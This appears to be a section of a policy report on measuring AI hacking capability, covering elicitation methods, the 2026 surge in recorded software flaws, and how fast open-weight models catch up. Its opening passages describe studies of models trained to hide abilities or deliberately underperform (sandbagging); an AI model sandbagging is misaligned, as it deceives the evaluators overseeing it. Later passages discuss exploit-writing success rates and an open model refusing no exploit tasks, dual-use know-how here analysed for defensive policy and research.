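Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password. A little extra training on good examples often restored it fully, and training on one hidden skill sometimes restored others.

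A model might also sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test, without anyone intending it to. If a later model stopped sandbagging, an old ability could look new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Better prompts did not reliably restore the hidden performance, but training on a single correct example did. That training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

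The experiments on older models described above used prompts and tools but not training of this kind. Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 might have done better after training on a few worked examples. Training on thousands of examples, however, would teach a model something new instead of revealing what it could already do, and no one has established where the line between the two falls.

A simpler problem is that testers often stop a model too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on very hard mathematics problems by an average of 12 percentage points. A much larger increase also raised scores by 12 points on a broad exam of expert knowledge, but it added almost nothing on medical questions, where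 scores had already levelled off.

The effect also depended on the model's age. On the mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. On short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's doubling times come from tests with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable but holds back recent models the most. Progress may therefore have been faster than the published trend.

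It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a new model with gains that come from extra time, by comparing its score from a long test with an old model's score from a short one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same limits, across a wide range of limits.

A model can also do better when it is told whether its answer was right. On the exam of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model received this feedback and 9 when it didn't. Such feedback seems unfair in an exam but is often realistic in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

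### Old and new models with old and new scaffolds

Testing both models with both scaffolds gives four results. In this invented example, each figure is the share of attacks that succeed.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| New model | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Gain from model | 30 points | 50 points | |

Someone who sees only the first and last attacks will notice a rise from 10% to 80%, or 70 points. The new model alone adds 30 points and the new scaffold alone adds 20. The other 20 points appear only when an attacker has both, which statisticians call an interaction:

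80 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 20

In the table, withholding the new model when the new scaffold is public lowers attackers' success rate from 80% to 30%, and keeping the scaffold secret when the model is public lowers it to 40%. If the old model had reached 75% with the new scaffold, withholding the new model would have made little difference.

ExploitBench is a real example of this test, although it compares two rival models from the same spring. Lee and Brumley ran each model with and without automatic coaching. The coaching prompted a model to test its work if it had not done so for 50 turns, to finish up once it had used three quarters of its turns, and to keep going if it tried to stop early. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model could turn into at least a basic building block for an exploit.

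| | Without coaching | With coaching | Gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 9 |
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 2 |
| Mythos's lead | 22 | 15 | |

Here the interaction is −7, because coaching helped GPT-5.5 more. This is partly because Mythos could improve by at most six flaws. But coaching did not help either model complete more exploits. GPT-5.5 still completed none, and Mythos completed 16 with coaching and 18 without. A better scaffold could therefore narrow the gap between the models in the middle of the task, but not at the end.

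Scaffolds don't suit every model equally. With coaching, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro built a basic component on only 8 flaws, compared with 16 without it, partly because its runs failed more often. If evaluators test an old model only with a scaffold designed for a new one, they may underestimate the old model. They should let someone adapt the scaffold to each model and report the best result.

Letting an older model try many times is also a kind of scaffold. If every attempt at a Firefox exploit had the same independent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would need about 160 attempts to match the 72% success rate that Mythos had with a single attempt. Mythos costs about five times as much per token, so if the attempts were equally long, Opus 4.6 would still cost roughly 30 times as much. Both of Opus 4.6's successes may also have involved unusually easy flaws, in which case more attempts would not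 have helped it exploit the others.

One of the four results for finding flaws is still missing, because none of these experiments gave an older model the same 1,000 runs on OpenBSD that Mythos had. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence does not separate the model's ability from the scaffold and the amount of searching. The missing test would have cost less than $20,000 at Mythos's prices, a small fraction of the $100 million that Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing.

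### When steady progress looks like a leap

As in the 20-step attack described earlier, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole attack, so a model can improve steadily and still appear to gain an ability suddenly. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones succeeded independently with probability p, and any failure ended the attack, a model would finish with probability p³².

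| Success per step | Average steps completed | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A model with a 90% chance of completing each step almost always fails at the attack, while one with a 97% chance succeeds more than a third of the time. Ten attempts by the weaker model would probably all fail, and evaluators would report that the stronger model was the first to finish.

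This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty, a model can often retry, and one step that it doesn't understand may stop it every time. But the averages for The Last Ones fit the pattern fairly well. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos completed 22, which would correspond to success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. At those rates, the models would finish 22% and 46% of the time. A model that finishes 22% of the time would fail all of ten attempts about one time in eleven. So Mythos may have finished when earlier models didn't because of a moderate improvement and some luck.

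Researchers had a similar argument about language models several years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks that small models could not do and larger ones could, such as some kinds of arithmetic. Scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply. The paper called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models' results.

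In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the sharp rise often came from the scoring. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer, a model scores only if it gets all five digits right. When they gave credit for nearly right answers, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

Scoring with partial credit is better for predicting what the next model will do. But an attack that fails at the last step may do little damage, so steady progress in a model's reliability can cause a sudden rise in harm.

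However, all-or-nothing scoring probably does not explain Mythos's results with exploits. In the Firefox test, success rose from 0.8% to 72%. For success over a long chain of independent steps to rise that much, the failure rate per step has to fall about 15-fold, however long the chain is. Going from 90% to 97% in the example above takes only a threefold fall. ExploitBench also gives credit for 16 separate stages, and Mythos was still far ahead at the later ones. It got past the barrier that isolates V8 from the rest of the browser on 21 flaws, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

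## The doubling of recorded software vulnerabilities in 2026

If AI has made software flaws easier to find, public records of flaws should be growing. Most publicly known flaws receive a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. By mid-November 2026, the programme had published about 100,000 CVEs for the year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The programme took until April 2018 to publish its first 100,000, according to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018).

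### From a flaw to a number

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's developers, who check it and write a fix. One of the several hundred organisations that can issue CVE numbers, often the software's maker, then publishes a number and a short description. The finder may also set a deadline and publish the details when it passes, even if there is no fix. Anthropic has allowed 90 days, so a flaw it reported in April might not enter the records until July.

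A CVE therefore shows that somebody found and reported a flaw, not that anybody attacked it. Poleg's *Software vulnerabilities published per month* notes that the count depends on how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations are allowed to issue CVE numbers and how readily they issue them. The Linux kernel developers, for example, knowingly assign CVE numbers to some bugs that are not security flaws, because they hold that any bug could be one, according to jericho.blog (2026).

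### How many flaws attackers exploited

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company that tracks attacks, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

A steady share sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means that the number of exploited flaws doubled too:

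2025: 1.4% × 48,150 = 674

2026: 1.4% × 100,222 = 1,403

The share may not have been steady, though. Miravi's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted only 422 exploited flaws for 2025, about 1% of that year's total. On that baseline, the number of exploited flaws more than tripled. Roytman of Empirical Security, quoted on longform.social, put the 2025 figure at about 700, which fits the 1.4% much better. Attackers may also start using a flaw long after its publication, so the figure for any year can keep growing.

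Counts of exploited flaws have risen more slowly than CVEs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that it has confirmed were used in attacks. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that additions to this list rose by 37% in a year, while CVEs rose by 105%. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

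| Measure of exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of all CVEs | 674 | 1,403 (to 13 November) | 108% |
| Google's count | 127 | 141 (to August) | 67% at an annual rate |
| Additions to CISA's list | – | – | 37% |

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase as almost 100%, perhaps because it compares the same eight months of each year. If CISA's list is representative, the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited fell by about a third. Something similar happened in 2024, when the number of CVEs rose by 38% while additions to CISA's list went from 187 to 186, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research unit.

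CISA's list misses some attacks. In November 2026 VulnCheck published identification numbers for many flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for keeping medical records, and set up decoy copies of the program. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys eventually recorded attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was on CISA's list.

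The OpenEMR case also suggests that publishing more flaws can lead to more attacks even if attackers become no more capable, because every published flaw gives them something to try. Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using published flaws, rather than to a large number of new zero-days.

### New issuers and poor reports

Some of the growth in CVEs is administrative. GitHub issued 4,313 CVEs from January to April 2026, compared with 785 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) attributes this increase to a larger team and a campaign to number flaws already in GitHub's own database. He calculates that GitHub accounted for more than half of all growth over those months. VulnCheck, which issues CVE numbers as well as counting them, went from issuing 26 to 837.

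*The First CVE Wave* (AppSec Adventures, 2026) reports that GitHub said its increase came from many reporters and projects. More people using AI to search for flaws could explain this, but so could a campaign to assign CVE numbers to old entries, since those entries also came from many people.

Counting only the old issuers removes the effect of new ones. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* follows twenty large vendors, which published 433 high-severity flaws in July 2025 and 2,363 in July 2026. Their critical flaws rose from 63 to 703. Over the same period, the monthly total for all issuers rose from 3,933 to 9,919. Serious flaws from these vendors grew much faster than the total and account for about a third of its growth, or more if the high-severity figures leave out critical flaws. Some vendors may have changed how they report or rate flaws, but this is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise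 across such a large group.

Poor reports can inflate the count of CVEs only if an issuer accepts them. Anthropic's scanner for open-source software sent reports to the developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 reports that are public, the developers rejected 19, rated six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The rejected reports wasted the developers' time but shouldn't add to the count.

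Real but unimportant flaws do add to the increase. Gamblin forecast that fewer than 1% of the CVEs issued by GitHub and VulnCheck from May to December would need immediate action. In that forecast, a flaw needs immediate action if it is on CISA's list or has an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%.

### The timing of the surge

If stronger models caused the surge, most of it should have come after the announcement of Mythos on 7 April.

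| Period in 2026 | CVEs per month |
|---|---|
| January | 4,283 |
| February | 4,420 |
| March | 5,930 |
| April (Mythos announced on the 7th) | 5,660 |
| May to August, average | about 9,400 |
| September to mid-November, average | about 16,000 |

The figures for January to April come from Gamblin. The two averages also use the website Zero Day Clock's total of 57,883 for the first eight months and CVE.ICU's total for mid-November.

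The rise in March came too early for the announcement to have caused it. It is less clear whether the first four months were unusual. Gamblin found that they were 46% above the pace implied by a February forecast of 43,757 CVEs for the year from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a nonprofit. But Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the forecast's median as 59,427. If the same seasonal pattern is applied to that total, the first four months were only about 8% above forecast.

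The later rise is harder to dismiss. Gamblin's new forecast for July, based on data through the end of April that included GitHub's faster pace, was 5,761 CVEs. The actual number was 9,919, 72% higher. Epoch AI found a similar change among established issuers. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, estimated that these issuers published about 1,300 high-severity and critical CVEs in June. Epoch AI (2026) later raised the estimate to about 1,550, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos.

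Mythos could explain this timing, but so could other factors. GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos in some tests, went on public sale within weeks. The Mythos announcement may also have prompted companies to search their code with models they already had. Reporting delays make the cause harder to identify, because a 90-day disclosure deadline that began on 7 April would have ended on 6 July.

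Growth was fastest in the autumn, when Anthropic also widened access to its bug-hunting models, as Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The spread of existing capabilities could explain this growth, but models had also improved by then, and some of the new CVEs must have been for flaws that people had found months earlier.

### Firefox, cURL and Microsoft

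The cause is easier to identify in a single project, where the developers may know which tool found each flaw. Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 (64%) of the 423 security flaws it fixed in Firefox in April 2026. Earlier Anthropic models had found 22 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 148, two versions earlier.

The first tool to search a program tends to find the easiest flaws, leaving fewer for the next tool to find. Mythos searched Firefox after the earlier models and still found 12 times as many flaws as they did, which is fairly strong evidence that the better model mattered. However, Mozilla's staff were working around the clock by then, so they may also have searched much more of the code.

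The CVE totals reflect only part of this work. Mozilla issued 176 CVEs from January to April, fewer than the flaws that Mythos alone had found, so it must have grouped several flaws under one CVE or left some without one.

In cURL, by contrast, Mythos found its single minor flaw only after other AI tools had found a dozen or more. Those earlier finds show that less capable tools could already find real flaws in heavily tested code, so wider use of such tools could produce many new CVEs without any new capability. The cURL result doesn't show that Mythos was no better than those tools, because they may have left little for it to find, and cURL is far smaller than Firefox.

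Microsoft's figures are larger still. Cisco Talos counted an average of about 100 flaws a month in Microsoft's updates before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's before the fixes came out. These shares (0.3% and 0.07%) are much lower than 1.4%, but the comparison is unfair because attackers may exploit more of the flaws later on unpatched computers. Microsoft can use Mythos through Project Glasswing, but its monthly totals do not show how many flaws Mythos found.

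### Flaws waiting for a fix

Anthropic publishes a dashboard and a ledger of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. On 2 November the two showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. VulnCheck called this a "staggering failure", but most of the findings were candidates that no outside reviewer had checked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as valid.

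It is fairer to compare the 217 fixes with the number of flaws that Anthropic had reported to developers. The ledger listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed, though VulnCheck thinks an error inflates this figure. The fixes are about 4% of that total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later count of 629 fixes, which raises the share to 12% but still leaves a large backlog.

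VulnCheck could trace only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. The count of 442 is a minimum for Mythos's contribution, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

Because of the backlog, flaws that people found in 2026 will keep entering the records in 2027, even if everyone stops searching. A change in Anthropic's disclosure deadlines could also distort the monthly figures. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. A serious flaw reported in mid-December under the old rule and one reported in mid-February under the new rule would both reach their deadlines in mid-March. An analyst could mistake the resulting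 bump for a sudden improvement in AI.

Anthropic is shortening the deadlines because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The ledger lends this some support, since it listed two duplicate findings on 8 September and more than 1,600 on 2 November. VulnCheck believes that other people are finding and fixing these flaws first. If so, the duplicates are some of the best evidence of diffusion, because they show that many people can now find what Anthropic's models find. But the number may have risen because Anthropic began checking its list for repeats.

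### What would separate the causes

The totals support the conclusion that people are finding many more serious flaws, and AI is very likely the main reason. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Attackers are also exploiting more flaws than in 2025, though probably at most about twice as many. But the totals can't show how much of the surge comes from stronger models and how much from more people using existing models. They also don't show that software has become less secure.

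CVE records would be more useful if each listed the tool used to find the flaw, including the version of the model and any scaffold. VulnCheck had to combine several databases and read some advisories by hand to find the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. If discoveries with models released before April 2026 had risen as fast as the total, wider use or better elicitation would be the more likely cause.

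The finder's experience matters too. If most of the new flaws came from people who had never reported one before, that would suggest diffusion. If the same experts were each reporting five times as many as a year earlier, better models or scaffolds would be a more likely explanation, though the experts might also be spending more time and money on the search.

The age of a flaw would help most when combined with how thoroughly the program had already been searched. Finding a 20-year-old flaw in a program that experts have searched repeatedly may have required a new capability, while a flaw that old in a neglected program may have gone unfound because nobody looked. Many flaws in recent code would suggest that part of the rise comes from new software. OpenClaw, a new AI assistant, had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, according to figures posted by the Linux developer gregkh.

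Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the average age of newly reported flaws should fall as the backlog of old ones runs out. But if old flaws keep turning up in code that earlier models have searched thoroughly, the models are probably still getting better at finding them.

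## Open-weight models: measuring how fast a capability spreads

As long as Mythos ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled, the company could decide who used it, watch what they did and cut them off. A developer can do none of this with an open-weight model, because people can download, alter and keep it. Control over an ability therefore ends on the date when an open-weight model first matches the closed models in that ability.

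That date can also help explain a rise in harm. If a new kind of attack begins just after a closed model gains the necessary ability, the new ability is the most likely cause. If it begins half a year later, when an open-weight model matches it, wider access is a better explanation.

### Why abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the spread of AI abilities to the falling cost of training. Developers spend money on computing operations, and the operations produce a model with a certain level of performance. A longer version, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) published under the same title, puts this as a formula:

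p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance each year.

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify 93% of a standard set of pictures correctly. By 2021, it cost $5. The number of operations chips could perform per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the number of operations needed every nine months. Over four years, a 4-fold gain from chips and a 40-fold gain from algorithms together account for a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

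As costs fall, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the richest developers too.

Suppose a large investor spends $64 million on each model and a follower spends $1 million, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls fourfold every year. Ability X initially costs $256 million, and ability Y costs 16 times as much.

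| Year | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Large investor has | Follower has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $256 million | $4,096 million | – | – |
| 1 | $64 million | $1,024 million | X | – |
| 2 | $16 million | $256 million | X | – |
| 3 | $4 million | $64 million | X and Y | – |
| 4 | $1 million | $16 million | X and Y | X |
| 5 | $0.25 million | $4 million | X and Y | X |
| 6 | $0.06 million | $1 million | X and Y | X and Y |

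The follower gets X three years after the large investor, who by then has had Y for a year. The lag depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the speed at which costs fall:

lag = ln(64/1) / ln 4 = 3 years

If the large investor also doubled its budget every year, it would reach X after eight months and Y after two years. The lags would grow to 3.3 years for X and 4 years for Y. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others.

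If Y is dangerous, the large investor will reach it first, because dangerous abilities, like useful ones, mostly appear at high levels of performance. Pilz and colleagues therefore think that how the largest developers test and release their models matters most. They give two exceptions. A specialised biological model could become dangerous on a small budget, since AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A large developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until customers find out.

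The lead disappears if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a larger budget no longer produces a noticeably better system. Deepfakes may be approaching a similar ceiling, since a better model adds little once viewers can't tell a fake from the real thing.

The basic model assumes that developers can use only the models they train themselves, which is unrealistic when others give their models away. The basic model also fits poorly with recent lags, which are often about four months. If costs fell fourfold a year, a four-month lag would mean the leader was spending only 1.6 times as much as the follower. Either open-weight developers spend nearly as much as the leaders, or they have cheaper ways of catching up.

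### Dating an ability

To measure a lag, an evaluator chooses a score on some test and finds the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it. The evaluator can also find when a model that fits on a home computer first reached the score. This date is normally later, because the best open-weight models are too large to fit on one. The parameters of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, while a home computer's graphics card holds tens of gigabytes at most.

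People can rent a large enough computer instead, and it need not cost much. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one long attempt to take over a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The date when a capability reaches home computers therefore matters most for people who want to hide what they are doing even from a hosting company.

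The measured lag of open-weight models depends on which dates are compared. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index of general ability, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, matched Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. But Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so open-weight models were then 93 days behind, counting from Fable 5.1's release.

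The lag falls when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. If each new leading open-weight model started 64 days behind and led for 90 days, the lag would run from 64 to 154 days and average 109. Figures from release days alone therefore make open-weight models look closer than they usually are. Raschka's release-day figures also vary, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in December 2026, with no obvious trend.

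### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for hacking, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the opposite pattern in that older model. Its general ability was similar to that of a closed model from six months earlier, but its hacking ability was similar to that of one from four months earlier.

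| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
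| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement about hacking probably comes from timing. Closed models improved suddenly in April 2026, with Mythos and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before that jump. An open-weight model that falls just short of the new level will still match a closed model from before April, and its measured lag will keep growing. AISI warned that its estimate of 4–7 months did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

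The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to the truth. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on a software benchmark that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

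Easy tests can hide the gap. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored above 95% on three sets of school mathematics problems, although GLM-5.2 was far behind on harder programming tasks. AISI found that the gap was wider on longer tasks, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on simulated networks.

CAISI combines many tests into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses data on which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solved a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time, or ten times for every failure, if it had 400 more points. The method can compare models that took different tests, but the result is less certain when a model has taken only a few.

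A single model's lag can differ depending on what is measured. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the two institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that it completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts. Mythos had first done this in April, less than four months before K3's planned open release. But K3 completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6, which was more than five months old. K3 also failed to produce a full exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models produced one for about 20. The lag for that ability had not yet ended, so its length was still unknown.

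The same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It reports that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

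CAISI also measured the closed models' abilities with some of their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure the frontier, but a criminal using the public version has to get past those safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. The practical gap between open and closed models is therefore smaller for that criminal than the gap CAISI measured.

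### Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then measured the effect on a test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The figures come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

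| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, probably because writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Outsiders can't check the comparison, since the test is Moonshot's own and the version trained on the material is not public.

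Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. Anyone who had downloaded K3 could therefore have trained it further themselves, given enough money and skill. Someone could likewise train K3.1 Pro on hacking material and perhaps win back the lost points, although the removal makes this more expensive.

Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If so, the release spread an existing capability and did not advance the frontier. But some users, such as a hospital that is not allowed to send its records to another company or a fraudster whom Anthropic has banned, can use only open-weight models. The capability was new to them, because between July and October the best model they could run went from solving about a third of these tasks to solving more than four fifths.

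However, users of open-weight models may not have got this capability from K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reported a higher score for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model. The marginal risk of K3.1 Pro on this test therefore depends on the baseline. It scored 48 points higher than K3 but 5 points lower than V4.1-Flash. Without the removal, it would have beaten V4.1-Flash, and users of open-weight models would have had access to a level of capability they did not yet have.

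If open-weight models have caught up while the frontier stayed still, it is reasonable to expect no new kind of attack but more attackers, including some whom no AI company can see or ban. The increase in attackers would be easy to miss in the companies' threat reports.

### Copying a model through its answers

A follower can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Distillation therefore has an access effect without the matching performance effect, because it makes the leader's level cheaper to reach but doesn't help the leader go further.

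Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic had already made public accusations involving about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A short lag isn't enough to confirm such accusations, because a company that had found a cheaper way to train would catch up just as quickly.

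The pattern of a model's strengths is slightly better evidence. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this gap. One possible reason is that a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier none to learn from, even if it freely answers ordinary programming questions.

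If that is what held K3 back, the protection didn't last long. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was far better at writing exploits, which Moonshot attributes to its own training. Safeguards on a closed model may delay other developers from copying a dangerous skill, but they can't stop them from developing it independently.

Distillation also means that the terms of a model's release affect how long the lag lasts, because a follower can't easily copy a model it can't use. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale, which denied it to copiers as well as attackers, although both groups soon had a comparable model to try in GPT-5.5.

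### Using the lag to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. This assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first at a few large companies and then spread whether or not anyone approves. If those companies test their models early and warn the people at risk, defenders can use the strongest models to repair software before attackers have anything similar.

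Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, made this case in 2025 and called the interval an "adaptation buffer". She argued that trying to stop the spread permanently was unrealistic and would push governments towards authoritarian controls, so they should use the interval to adapt instead.

Defenders have less time to prepare than the full lag. Suppose open-weight models are 180 days behind. If a company needs 30 days to discover what its model can do, and software makers need another 90 to fix the flaws the model finds, everyone else has 60 days to install the fixes. Project Glasswing gave defenders this kind of head start, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software were still unfixed in early November.

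Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before most users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click once. Defenders who rely on the lag therefore have to get updates to users faster as well as find more flaws.

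Defenders appear to be responding. After a wave of serious flaws in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into repairs. The Wall Street Journal had reported that security responders were under strain, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. Lambert may be right, but responders would also be under strain if they were starting to fall behind.

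### Slowing the spread

The alternative is to make the lag longer. Developers can keep weights private, remove dangerous material from training data or block customers who seem to be copying a model. The case for this is strongest with open weights, because a developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

Such measures mostly delay the spread of a capability. In the example of the large investor and the follower, even a permanent restriction that made ability X four times as expensive for the follower would delay the follower by one year, because costs fall fourfold every year. A year could still be very valuable to defenders, so the two approaches work better together.

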